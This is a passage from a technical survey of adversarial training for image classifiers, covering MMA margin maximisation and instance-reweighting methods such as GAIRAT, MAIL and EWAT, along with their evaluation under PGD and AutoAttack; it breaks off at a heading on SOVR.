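Let d(x) be the input margin of an image and d_max a cap that the user chooses. MMA aims to minimise

Σ over correctly classified images of max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · Σ over misclassified images of CE(x, y)

where β is a weight. With d_max = 12/255, an image with a margin of 5/255 adds 7/255 to the first sum, and an image with a margin of 12/255 or more adds nothing. Without the cap, the network could lower the objective by pushing easy images ever further from the boundary while neglecting the others.

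A support vector machine, the classic large-margin classifier, maximises the smallest margin in the training set. MMA maximises the average capped margin, so it can leave a few margins very small if this makes others larger.

### Why training at the boundary enlarges the margin

The margin is hard to differentiate because it is the solution of a minimisation over the perturbations that change the decision, and this set depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, which supports the weight update in standard adversarial training, requires the set to stay fixed when the weights change.

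Write the logit margin with its sign reversed, as a function of the perturbation:

L(δ) = max_{j≠y} z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)

The loss L is negative where the network classifies correctly and zero on the decision boundary. The shortest perturbation that brings L to zero is δ*. If a weight update lowers L at δ*, the network now classifies that perturbed input correctly, and a perturbation must be longer than δ* to reach the boundary.

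Ding and colleagues proved that the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights θ is a multiple of the gradient of L at δ*:

∇_θ d(x) = −c · ∇_θ L(δ*), with c = ⟨∇‖δ*‖, ∇_δ L(δ*)⟩ / ‖∇_δ L(δ*)‖²

The paper's printed formula lacks the minus sign, but the proof requires it because the margin grows when the loss falls. Under L2 distance, c is one divided by the length of ∇_δ L, so a given change in the loss moves the boundary less where the loss is steeper.

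In the linear example from the first section, g(x) = 3x_1 − x_2 + b with g(x) = 0.4, the L2 margin is 0.4/√10 = 0.126 and c is 1/√10 = 0.316. Raising b by 0.1 lowers L by 0.1 everywhere, so the margin should grow by 0.1c = 0.032. Computing the new margin directly gives the same result, 0.5/√10 = 0.158.

The formula holds if δ* is unique, the norm and L are twice continuously differentiable near it, and a certain matrix of their derivatives is invertible. ReLU activations and the L∞ norm each break the smoothness condition. A weaker result holds for ReLU networks. If δ* is unique, some change of the weights lowers L at δ*, and a small enough step in that direction enlarges the margin. Uniqueness matters because, if two boundary points are equally close, pushing one away may leave the other where it was.

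MMA uses only the direction of this gradient and drops the factor c, which differs between images. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) describes a later method, DyART, that follows the change in the margin more closely.

### From the logit margin to cross-entropy

In practice, Ding and colleagues found the gradients of L unstable. They jump whenever a different wrong class takes the lead, and they ignore all the other wrong classes. MMA therefore replaces the maximum with a smooth version, the soft logit margin loss:

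SLM(x, y) = log Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j) − z_y

SLM is never smaller than L and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes. It reaches zero exactly when the true class has a probability of 0.5. For example, if the true class has a probability of 0.5 and the other two classes have 0.3 and 0.2, SLM is zero, but L is −0.51 and the network is still correct. A search that uses SLM therefore stops at or before the true boundary, and the shortest distance at which SLM reaches zero is a lower bound on the true margin.

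MMA uses cross-entropy because its gradient, with respect to both the weights and the image, is (1 − p_y) times the gradient of SLM, so the two losses have the same descent direction for any single image. At the exact stopping point, p_y is 0.5, so the factor is 0.5 and the cross-entropy is log 2, or 0.69, for every image. In standard AT the factor varies widely. It is 0.95 for an image whose true-class probability the attack has reduced to 0.05, and 0.1 for an image whose probability is still 0.9. MMA thus removes much of the extra weight that cross-entropy gives to images far on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

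### Searching for the shortest perturbation

MMA approximates δ* with a method called Adaptive Norm PGD. The training code stores one length per image, the margin it found in the previous epoch. The search then works as follows:

1. Run PGD on SLM with the stored length as ε. On CIFAR-10 it takes ten steps, each a quarter of that length.
2. Keep the direction of the resulting perturbation and vary only its length.
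3. If the network still classifies the perturbed image correctly, look for the boundary between the current length and a maximum of 1.05 · d_max. Otherwise look between zero and the current length.
4. Halve the interval ten times, each time keeping the half in which SLM changes sign.

In the earlier linear example, the true L∞ margin is 0.1. Suppose d_max is 0.2, so the maximum is 0.21, and the stored length is 0.06. PGD lowers the first value by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06, which leaves g at 0.4 − 4 · 0.06 = 0.16. The network is still correct, so the boundary must lie further out.

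| Length tried | g at that length | New interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | −0.14 | 0.06 to 0.135 |
| 0.0975 | 0.01 | 0.0975 to 0.135 |
| 0.116 | −0.065 | 0.0975 to 0.116 |

After ten halvings the interval is 0.00015 wide, and the code stores a length of about 0.1 for the next epoch. If the network still classifies the image correctly at the maximum length, MMA treats the margin as larger than d_max and does not train on a perturbed version of the image.

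Bisection corrects the length of the perturbation but not its direction. If PGD had changed only the first value, the search would have placed the boundary at 0.4/3 = 0.133, a third farther away than it really is. PGD can often take many directions in a deep network, so MMA can easily overestimate a margin during training, just as a weak attack does in a test.

### The training step and the clean loss

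For each batch, the code first splits the images by whether the network currently classifies them correctly. It runs the search on the correct ones, updates their stored lengths, and then takes one gradient step on a sum of cross-entropies with these weights:

| Image | Weight on clean image | Weight on perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 1 | none |
| Correct, margin below d_max | 1/3 | 2/3 |
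| Correct, margin of d_max or more | 1/3 | none |

The training loss is one third ordinary clean cross-entropy on all images and two thirds MMA loss, which also includes the misclassified images. Ding and colleagues tried equal weights and the reverse split too, but this split worked best in early CIFAR-10 runs.

The data loader has to return each image's index so that the code can look up its stored length. With random crops and flips, the stored length comes from a slightly different version of the image, but it is only a starting point. Bisection adds ten forward passes to PGD and needs no gradients.

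MMA training includes the clean loss to help the search. Ding and colleagues took PGD perturbations that had failed to fool a network and plotted the logit margin along the line from the clean image to the perturbed one. The curves were flatter for a network trained without the clean loss than for one trained with standard AT, which leaves PGD little gradient to follow. Adding the clean loss made most curves steeper.

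Oddly, at d_max = 32/255 the extra clean loss lowered clean accuracy from 86.1% to 84.4%. It raised average robust accuracy over eight values of ε from 21.1% to 22.5%. The proposed explanation is that steeper curves let PGD find better perturbations during training, so the network becomes more robust but less accurate on clean images. In a second pair of runs with another seed, clean accuracy fell by a similar amount, but robust accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

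### What a fixed ε does to the margin

Ding and colleagues used the same reasoning to analyse standard AT. Let ρ be the highest value of L within ε of an image, and suppose that a weight update lowers this maximum. They proved that the distance at which L first reaches the old value ρ cannot shrink. What this implies for the margin depends on ε:

- If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero and the distance is the margin itself, so the margin does not shrink.
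- If ε is smaller than the margin, ρ is at most zero. L reaches ρ at or before the boundary, so the update raises a lower bound on the margin.
- If ε is larger than the margin, ρ is at least zero. L reaches ρ at or beyond the boundary, so the update raises only an upper bound, and the margin itself may shrink.

A one-dimensional example shows how the last case can go wrong. Suppose L(δ) = 0.5(δ − 2), with δ in units of 1/255, so the margin, where L = 0, is 2. With ε = 8, the highest loss is 3. An update that changes the loss to L(δ) = 0.3(δ − 1) lowers the highest loss to 2.1, which counts as progress in standard AT. The distance at which L reaches 3 grows from 8 to 11, but the margin falls from 2 to 1.

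The theorem uses the logit margin, but its lower-bound result holds approximately for cross-entropy if ε is no larger than the distance at which SLM reaches zero. The theorem also covers only one update on one image, whereas a real update changes the whole network for a batch of images.

One prediction is easy to test. Early in training nearly all margins are small, so a large fixed ε should cause trouble, and letting ε grow should help. Ding and colleagues compared standard AT with a version called PGDLS, in which ε rises linearly from zero over the first 50 epochs:

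| Final ε in training | Clean, fixed ε | Clean, growing ε | Robust at 8/255, fixed ε | Robust at 8/255, growing ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.1% | 85.6% | 46.5% | 46.2% |
| 16/255 | 68.9% | 70.7% | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| 24/255 | 10.9% | 58.4% | 10.3% | 41.1% |
| 32/255 | 10.0% | 38.8% | 10.0% | 25.0% |

At 24/255 and above, training with a fixed ε produces a network that does little better than guessing. Increasing ε during training prevents this, as the theory predicts, but makes almost no difference at the usual 8/255.

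### Results under PGD

Measuring the margins of training images is the most direct test of whether MMA achieves its aim. Standard AT with an L2 limit of 2.5 left 37.8% of 500 training images with margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% for MMA with d_max = 3. Ding and colleagues conclude that standard AT, unlike MMA, "gives up" on hard images.

However, the two networks differ greatly in clean accuracy. On test images it is 65.2% for the standard AT network and 82.1% for MMA, and every misclassified image has a margin of zero by definition. Much of the gap in the histograms may therefore come from an ε that was too large for standard AT. With an L2 limit of 1, standard AT did about as well as MMA on the first 1,000 test images:

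| L2 training | Clean | Mean margin | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT, ε = 2.5 | 65.2% | 1.19 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 |
| Standard AT, ε = 1 | 83.8% | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 |
| MMA, d_max = 2 | 84.2% | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 |
| MMA, d_max = 3 | 81.2% | 1.09 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 |

For the main L∞ comparison, Ding and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-4 networks with either MMA or standard AT for 50,000 updates each. For MMA, they kept the checkpoint with the largest average margin on 5,000 held-out images, estimated with the same search used in training. They attacked each network with ten runs of 100-step PGD and with adversarial examples made on 31 other networks, and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. In the table below, MMA-12 means MMA with d_max = 12/255, and AT-8 means standard AT with ε = 8/255. The paper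 calls AT-8 "PGD-8", where the 8 refers to ε, not the number of steps.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% | 1.6% | 20.0% |
| AT-16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% | 7.0% | 23.2% |
| AT-24 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| MMA-12 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 19.2% |
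| MMA-20 | 86.6% | 66.9% | 46.9% | 29.8% | 16.6% | 3.3% | 21.7% |
| MMA-32 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 18.9% | 4.8% | 22.5% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 33.0% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 23.7% |

The last column averages over eight values of ε, from 4/255 to 32/255.

MMA is far less sensitive to its main setting, d_max, than standard AT is to ε. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points, while raising ε from 8/255 to 16/255 in standard AT lowers it by 16.3. This is because d_max only sets an upper limit on the perturbation size. MMA perturbs an image with a margin of 5/255 by about 5/255 whether d_max is 12/255 or 32/255, while standard AT with ε = 24/255 perturbs the same image by the full 24/255.

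AT-8 and MMA-32 have similar clean accuracy, so their robustness can be compared fairly. MMA-32's robust accuracy is 2.9 points lower than AT-8's at 4/255, but 4.9 points higher at 12/255 and 6.6 points higher at 16/255. Its lead of 0.7 points at 8/255 is within the variation between runs, since a second MMA-32 network trained with another seed had 46.0% robust accuracy there. The advantage at larger ε held for both seeds.

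TRADES is more robust than MMA-32 up to 12/255 and slightly less robust at 16/255 and above. The comparison favours TRADES because its released network, a WideResNet-34-10, is much larger.

The effect of a fixed ε is clearer on MNIST, where a network trained with standard AT at ε = 0.3 had a robust accuracy of 91.8% against attacks at ε = 0.3 but 0.2% at ε = 0.4. MMA with d_max = 0.45 had 92.6% and 85.2%. Standard AT with ε increasing to 0.45 during training did slightly better than MMA, at 93.3% and 87.3%. On this easier task, a single schedule for all images worked at least as well as a separate ε for each.

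### A warning in the transfer attacks

The attacks made on other networks turned out to matter a great deal for MMA and hardly at all for the other methods. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD on the network's own gradients, and then with the transferred examples added:

| Training | 8/255, own gradients | 8/255, with transfer | 16/255, own gradients | 16/255, with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
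| AT-8 | 46.5% | 46.5% | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 52.9% | 18.3% | 18.2% |
| MMA-12 | 43.6% | 43.4% | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| MMA-32 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 30.0% | 18.9% |
| MMA-32 without clean loss | 53.7% | 46.3% | 32.9% | 16.0% |

An attack that uses the network's own gradients should rarely miss adversarial examples that can be found by attacking a different network and transferring the results. On MMA-32, the first attack missed such examples for 3% of test images at 8/255 and 11% at 16/255. Including the clean loss in training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and a larger d_max made it worse.

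Ding and colleagues reported these gaps and used the lower figures in their main results. They thought gradient masking was unlikely because, on the first 100 test images, SPSA found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. The gaps were much smaller on MNIST, so they suspected that the dataset also contributed to them.

### Results under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein tested the released MMA-32 network and Mądry and colleagues' standard AT network at 8/255:

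| Attack | MMA-32 | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 84.36% | 87.14% |
| Figure in the original evaluation | 47.18% | 47.04% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 50.12% | 44.75% |
| Untargeted APGD on DLR | 50.26% | 46.03% |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | 41.74% | 44.28% |
| Untargeted FAB | 47.18% | 45.41% |
| Targeted FAB | 42.47% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 55.53% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 41.44% | 44.04% |

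MMA-32 is more accurate than the standard AT network under every untargeted attack but less accurate under both targeted ones. Changing the DLR attack from untargeted to targeting each wrong class in turn lowers MMA-32's accuracy by 8.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the standard AT network. Tuning an untargeted attack does not have the same effect. MMA-32's accuracy under PGD stayed between 49.7% and 51.7% across three losses and three step sizes, with or without momentum. Square Attack is weaker than the gradient attacks, so the usual test for gradient masking does not reveal a problem.

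The MMA network is also much smaller than the other network (a WideResNet-28-4 against a WideResNet-34-10), but size is unlikely to explain the result. Under the attacks of Ding and colleagues, their own small AT-8 network had 46.5% robust accuracy, compared with 44.7% for Mądry and colleagues' large network. Those attacks were accurate for standard AT, since AutoAttack lowered the large network's robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, but they overestimated MMA-32's by 5.7 points.

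Ma and colleagues confirmed the AutoAttack figure, measuring 41.5%, and their own ensemble lowered it to 41.3%. Their untargeted results are less certain because the clean accuracies of MMA and the "Dynamic" method are swapped between their tables. They list MMA at 48.0% under PGD and 43.8% under margin decomposition. If the whole rows are swapped, the MMA figures are 51.4% and 44.9%, which fit Croce and Hein's PGD results better. On either reading, margin decomposition closes about two thirds of the gap between PGD and AutoAttack.

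A proposed explanation for the gap is how MMA moves the decision boundary. Each perturbed image lies at the edge of the nearest wrong class, and training pushes that edge back until another class is nearest. Over many epochs, this evens out the distances to all the wrong classes, and the network's predictions over those classes become nearly uniform. Label smoothing has a similar effect, and it can also mislead untargeted attacks such as PGD.

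This account fits the large difference between targeted and untargeted attacks, but Ma and colleagues tested only label smoothing in a controlled experiment, not MMA. The boundary search during training may add to the problem because it is also untargeted. When it misses the nearest boundary, MMA overestimates the margin and trains on a point further away instead of the nearer weak spot.

The L2 network's robust accuracy fell much less, from 66.18% to 66.09% at an L2 limit of 0.5, and targeting lowered the DLR figure by only 0.4 points. The reason may be its smaller cap relative to the test ε, rather than the norm. Its d_max was 1, twice the test ε, while the cap for MMA-32 was four times the test ε. The transfer gaps also suggest this, since MMA-12 had almost no gap at 8/255, while an L2 network with d_max = 3 had a gap of 4.2 points at an L2 limit of 2. Croce and Hein tested only one CIFAR-10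 network for each norm, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

Even where MMA's figure is reliable, it is not the highest. A network that Rony and colleagues trained on minimum-length L2 perturbations, a method closely related to MMA, had 66.4% robust accuracy and 1.0 point more clean accuracy than MMA, though it used a larger architecture. On MNIST, AutoAttack lowered MMA's robust accuracy from 92.6% to 91.4%, which is 2.9 points above Mądry and colleagues' network and 1.4 points below TRADES.

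### Robustness at many ε or at one

A test at 8/255 is not quite a test of what MMA tries to achieve. Let ρ(ε) be the share of images that are robust at ε. The area under this curve up to d_max equals the average capped margin:

∫ from 0 to d_max of ρ(ε) dε = average over images of min(d(x), d_max)

MMA enlarges the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, which equals the average margin, while a test at a single perturbation size measures one point on that curve. Suppose one network gives two images margins of 7/255 and 25/255, and another gives both a margin of 9/255. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the first network has 50% robust accuracy and the second has 100%, although the first network's average margin is 16/255 and the second's is 9/255.

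There is a good case for reporting the whole curve. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 papers on robustness at three major conferences gave results for only one ε, mostly without giving a concrete reason. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by how far each one's curve lies below the best curve in the pool, which removes the need to pick a reference ε. Such a measure suits MMA better than the usual leaderboard does.

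An average over many ε also depends on which values are included. Ding and colleagues used eight, giving 28/255 and 32/255 as much weight as 4/255 and 8/255, although MMA-32's accuracy under attack is only 2.0% and 0.8% at the two largest values. By their average, AT-16 is slightly more robust than MMA-32, so MMA-32's advantage over AT-16 is its much higher clean accuracy.

The bigger problem is that MMA's lead at larger ε was measured with PGD and transferred examples. At 16/255, MMA-32 leads AT-8 by 6.6 points, but this is in the range where PGD on the model's own gradients was most misleading. If AutoAttack lowered MMA-32's accuracy at 16/255 by as much as it did at 8/255, and left AT-8's nearly unchanged, less than one point of the lead would remain. Anyone who wants MMA for its robustness across a range of ε should therefore run targeted attacks at several values in that range and compare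 the results with standard AT using a growing ε.

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives each image its own ε without searching for the boundary. It sets ε according to how the network's confidence on that image ranks against its confidence on others.

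## Weighting examples by their closeness to the decision boundary

MMA changes how far the attack moves each image. A simpler way to focus on images near the decision boundary is to keep the attack and the loss of standard AT and change only how much each image counts:

weighted loss = average over images i of ω_i · CE(x_i′, y_i)

The weights ω_i average 1, and images closer to the boundary get larger weights. The two best-known methods of this kind, GAIRAT and MAIL, score about six to nine points higher than standard AT under PGD but lower under AutoAttack.

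### Counting attack steps: GAIRAT

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) observes that even large networks struggle to fit adversarial examples. A ResNet-18 easily learns every clean CIFAR-10 training image, but after 100 epochs of standard adversarial training it still makes many errors on the perturbed ones. The paper argues that a network should devote its limited capacity to images whose predicted class an attack can easily change. It also argues that the loss is a poor way to identify these images, because adversarial training pushes down the largest losses.

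GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting PGD steps. Let κ be the number of steps, out of K = 10, for which the network still classifies the image correctly. An image that the network misclassifies without any attack has κ = 0, and one that withstands the whole attack has κ = 10. The weight before scaling is

w = ½ · [1 + tanh(s + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))]

The constant s, which the paper calls λ, was 0 in the main experiments. A very large s makes all weights equal, which gives standard AT. With s = 0, the weight is 0.98 at κ = 3, 0.5 at κ = 5 and 0.00005 at κ = 10, so the formula comes close to either keeping an image at full weight or dropping it.

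The training code divides each weight by the batch average. Counting steps adds almost no computation, because PGD already computes the network's prediction at every step. All weights stay at 1 for the first 60 of 120 epochs, since distances to the boundary mean little before the network has learned a reasonable boundary.

### A continuous measure: MAIL

Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind MART, object that a step count takes only a few values and depends on the path of the attack. In their example, PGD stalled on an image after 14 steps and found no adversarial example in 50, so GAIRAT would treat the image as very safe. Yet a version of PGD with momentum and a better step size fooled the network on the same image at the fifteenth step.

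Their method, Margin-Aware Instance reweighting Learning (MAIL), uses the probability margin m of the perturbed image instead:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(a · (m − b)))

The slope a sets how sharply the weight falls as the margin grows, and the weight is 0.5 at m = b. (The paper writes γ and β for a and b.) MAIL-AT, which weights the cross-entropy of standard AT, uses a = 10 and b = −0.5. MAIL-TRADES, which weights the KL term of TRADES, uses a = 2 and b = 0. Both start weighting at epoch 75.

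Suppose three images in a three-class problem all belong to the first class. The attack changes the network's prediction for the first image after three steps and leaves it near the boundary, with probabilities of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and a probability margin of −0.1. The second image is far from the boundary and still has probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) under attack, giving a margin of 0.85. The network misclassifies the third image even without an attack, and the attack takes its probabilities to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), giving a margin of −0.7.

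For the near image, the GAIRAT formula gives ½ · (1 + tanh 2) = 0.98, and the MAIL-AT formula gives 1/(1 + exp(4)) = 0.018. For the far image, the results are 0.00005 and 0.000001. Scaled to average 1 over the three images, the weights are:

| Method | Near image | Far image | Misclassified image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | 1.49 | 0.0001 | 1.51 |
| MAIL-AT | 0.06 | 0.000005 | 2.94 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 1.10 | 0.31 | 1.60 |

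GAIRAT and MAIL-AT both give almost no weight to the far image. MAIL-AT also gives little weight to the near one, because its offset of −0.5 gives large weights only to images that are well on the wrong side of the boundary after the attack. Its published settings therefore give more weight to badly misclassified images than to images at the boundary.

The sign of the offset is worth checking in any implementation. The MAIL paper gives b = −0.5, but *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) lists b = 0.5 for its MAIL runs. Changing b from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the near image's weight before scaling from 0.018 to almost 1.

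### Gains under PGD

On a WideResNet-32-10, GAIRAT raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.0% to 57.8% at the best checkpoint, while clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The gain in robust accuracy was 7.0 points at the last checkpoint, so GAIRAT also seemed to reduce robust overfitting. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* offers the explanation that more and more training images withstand the attack once the learning rate drops, and in standard AT these easy images outweigh the hard ones.

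One result in the same paper already looked suspicious. A version built on TRADES had 63.3% robust accuracy under PGD-20 but 56.8% under a PGD attack with 40 larger steps and five restarts. Its accuracy fell by 6.6 points between the two attacks, compared with 2.1 points for ordinary TRADES.

The paper also reports that the CW attack lowers the robust accuracy of both GAIRAT and standard AT to around 40% on a ResNet-18, and attributes this to a mismatch between training with PGD and testing with another attack. But Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy under CW at 39.9% for GAIRAT and 51.6% for standard AT. A mismatch between attacks cannot explain that difference, because standard AT also trains on PGD examples.

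### The logit scaling attack

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found a very simple attack that exposes the problem. They multiplied the network's logits by a constant before the softmax, ran PGD on the resulting cross-entropy, and tested the images on the unchanged network. They tried constants from 0.01 to 100, and 10 worked best against GAIRAT:

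| Attack | Standard AT | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| PGD-20, logits × 10 | 52.6% | 43.9% |
| PGD-40, five restarts | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| PGD-40, five restarts, logits × 10 | 50.0% | 43.3% |

The figures without scaling come from the GAIRAT paper. Hitaj and colleagues measured those with scaling, after retraining GAIRAT with its published code. Scaling makes the attack weaker against standard AT and about seven to ten points stronger against GAIRAT. GAIRAT is 2.8 points less robust than standard AT when each network is judged by its lowest figure.

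A GAIRAT network's logits lie close together, and very small logits can misdirect an attack that maximizes cross-entropy. Suppose the logits are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and the first class is the true one. The cross-entropy gradient then splits its weight between the second and third classes 55 to 45, although the second is much easier to reach. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes the split to 88 to 12, so the attack concentrates on the second class. In a standard AT network, the logits are usually further apart, so scaling them up mostly shrinks the useful gradient.

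Adding steps does not have the same effect. Even 200 small PGD steps barely lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy.

### Results under AutoAttack

Wang and colleagues published AutoAttack results for both methods, including their own. These are averages over five runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Network and training | Clean | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard AT | 84.9% | 48.9% | 51.6% | 44.9% |
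| ResNet-18, GAIRAT | 83.2% | 54.8% | 39.9% | 33.4% |
| ResNet-18, MAIL-AT | 84.5% | 55.3% | 48.9% | 44.2% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 84.0% | 52.7% | 52.3% | 48.1% |
| ResNet-18, MAIL-TRADES | 81.8% | 53.7% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
| WideResNet-32-10, standard AT | 87.8% | 49.4% | 53.4% | 48.5% |
| WideResNet-32-10, GAIRAT | 86.3% | 58.7% | 45.6% | 40.3% |
| WideResNet-32-10, MAIL-AT | 84.8% | 58.9% | 51.3% | 47.1% |
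| WideResNet-32-10, TRADES | 86.4% | 54.9% | 56.2% | 53.4% |
| WideResNet-32-10, MAIL-TRADES | 84.0% | 57.4% | 56.2% | 53.9% |

On the ResNet-18, GAIRAT scores 5.9 points higher than standard AT under PGD but 11.5 points lower under AutoAttack. (Another table in the same paper lists a slightly higher AutoAttack figure for GAIRAT, 36.3%.) MAIL-AT scores 6.3 points higher than standard AT under PGD and 0.7 points lower under AutoAttack. The probability margin is therefore a much better basis for weights than the step count, but weighting the cross-entropy still doesn't improve robustness.

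*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) also reports that GAIRAT and MAIL beat standard AT under a single gradient-sign step and under PGD, but do much worse under CW, AutoAttack and an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. Kanai and colleagues ran the gradient-free SPSA attack, which should be weaker than PGD. Their standard AT ResNet-18 fit that expectation, with 56.8% robust accuracy under SPSA and 52.5% under PGD-100. But SPSA was stronger than PGD against both GAIRAT (47.4% robust accuracy under SPSA, 62.0% under PGD) and MAIL (49.1% and 55.0%), which is clear evidence of gradient masking.

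### Weighting the KL term

MAIL works better when combined with TRADES. MAIL-TRADES weights only the KL term, so an image far from the boundary still counts fully in the clean cross-entropy term. MAIL-TRADES also uses a gentle slope, which leaves the far image in the example with 0.31 of the average KL weight. Under AutoAttack, it gained 2.5 points over TRADES on the ResNet-18 and 0.5 points on the WideResNet.

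However, clean accuracy fell by 2.2 and 2.4 points. Raising λ from 3 to 5 in ordinary TRADES lowered clean accuracy by about as much and raised accuracy under PGD by 0.9 points. By that rough standard, the gain is worthwhile on the ResNet-18 but not on the WideResNet.

Results seem to depend heavily on the base loss and on which of its terms is weighted. GAIR-TRADES, the TRADES version of GAIRAT, weights the clean cross-entropy instead of the KL term. On a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 78.5% on clean images and 44.4% under AutoAttack, both well below ordinary TRADES. GAIR-TRADES also measures distance by step counts, so a comparison with MAIL-TRADES changes both the weighted term and the distance measure. Adding MAIL's weights to MART lowered its AutoAttack accuracy from 48.4% to 47.2% but raised its clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

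A variant of GAIRAT that uses 500,000 extra images avoids the large drop in robustness. For each image, it computes one KL term from a PGD example and another from a CW example. The GAIRAT weight only sets how a fixed total is divided between the two terms, so every image keeps its share of the training loss. According to *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, this variant had 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, only slightly above the 59.5% of the robust self-training method it modifies.

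ARoW, by Yang and colleagues, also varies the strength of the consistency term. It is derived from a new upper bound on robust error and regularises an image more strongly if an attack can easily change the network's prediction. If the network classifies a clean image confidently but a perturbation can change the prediction, ARoW gives the image a large weight, whereas MART gives it a small one because it bases its KL weight on the clean image. Yang and colleagues report gains in both clean and robust accuracy over existing methods.

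### What happens to the logit margins

Kanai and colleagues plotted histograms of the logit margins of perturbed CIFAR-10 training images to find out why weighting the cross-entropy fails. Standard AT produced two peaks, one near zero for hard images and one at large positive margins for easy ones. In *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing*, Li and Spratling (2023) describe a similar division, in which standard AT lowers its overall loss by sacrificing a considerable share of the training images.

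The margin histograms for GAIRAT, MAIL, MART and MMA have a single, sharper peak near zero, although weighting should move the peak there to larger margins. These methods did not raise the margins of the hard images and lowered those of the easy images, so the networks became easier to attack around images that standard AT had made fairly safe.

The average logit margins at the end of training show how much the methods differ:

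| Training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 3.66 | 6.96 |
| MART | 3.46 | 5.65 |
| EWAT | 2.25 | 5.69 |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| MMA | −0.56 | 2.73 |
| SOVR | 4.34 | 8.56 |

EWAT and SOVR, described below, are proposed remedies. The averages for GAIRAT and MAIL are close to zero on both networks, while MART's is only slightly below standard AT's on the ResNet-18. The diagnosis therefore fits GAIRAT and MAIL better than MART, although histograms with similar averages can have different shapes.

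Because small logit margins alone do not prove that a network is fragile, Kanai and colleagues also compared each margin with how fast the logits change around the image. They flagged an image if

z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k < ε · ( max_k ‖∇z_k‖₁ + ‖∇z_y‖₁ )

Rescaling the logits multiplies both sides by the same factor, so it cannot change the result. The test is rough, because a flagged image may still be robust and the gradients may grow larger elsewhere in the permitted range. Even so, most of the methods that favour boundary images had a larger share of flagged images than standard AT. Methods with a larger share of flagged test images also had lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

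### The entropy explanation and EWAT

Kim, Tack and colleagues offer another explanation in *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training*. They found that earlier weighting schemes make the internal features of different classes overlap. More predictions then have high entropy, meaning the probability is spread over several classes, and a targeted attack can easily change the predicted label.

The two explanations largely describe the same networks. If all ten logits lie close together, the true class has a small logit margin and the softmax probabilities are nearly equal, so the entropy is high. An attack can then easily change the prediction to any of several wrong classes, which is consistent with the success of targeted attacks.

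Kim and colleagues' method, EWAT, gives more weight to high-entropy predictions. With H_i for the entropy of the prediction on the perturbed image, its weight is

ω_i = 1 + H_i / (average H in the batch), where H_i = −Σ_k p_k(x_i′) · log p_k(x_i′)

The near, far and misclassified images in the earlier example have entropies of 0.94, 0.39 and 0.64, and weights of 2.43, 1.60 and 1.97. EWAT gives the uncertain near image more weight than the confidently misclassified one, the reverse of MAIL-AT. Because EWAT adds a weighted term to the ordinary cross-entropy instead of replacing it, the far image keeps 80% of the average weight, and no image can fall below half the average.

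This caution prevents most of the damage but also seems to limit the benefit. Kanai and colleagues tested EWAT on CIFAR-10 and found that it came within 0.3 points of standard AT under AutoAttack on both networks and was no better under PGD. They argue that the logit margin is more closely related to robustness than entropy. But both change when the logits are rescaled.

Entropy weights have since been used in adversarial distillation, where a small student network learns from a larger robust teacher. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) weights each image by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the student's adversarial example. Examples that fool the student but not the teacher mostly have low teacher entropy, so they get less weight. Entropy separates them from the others with an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.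 Weighting by the teacher's entropy on the clean image instead gave lower robustness.

### Changing the loss on hard images: SOVR

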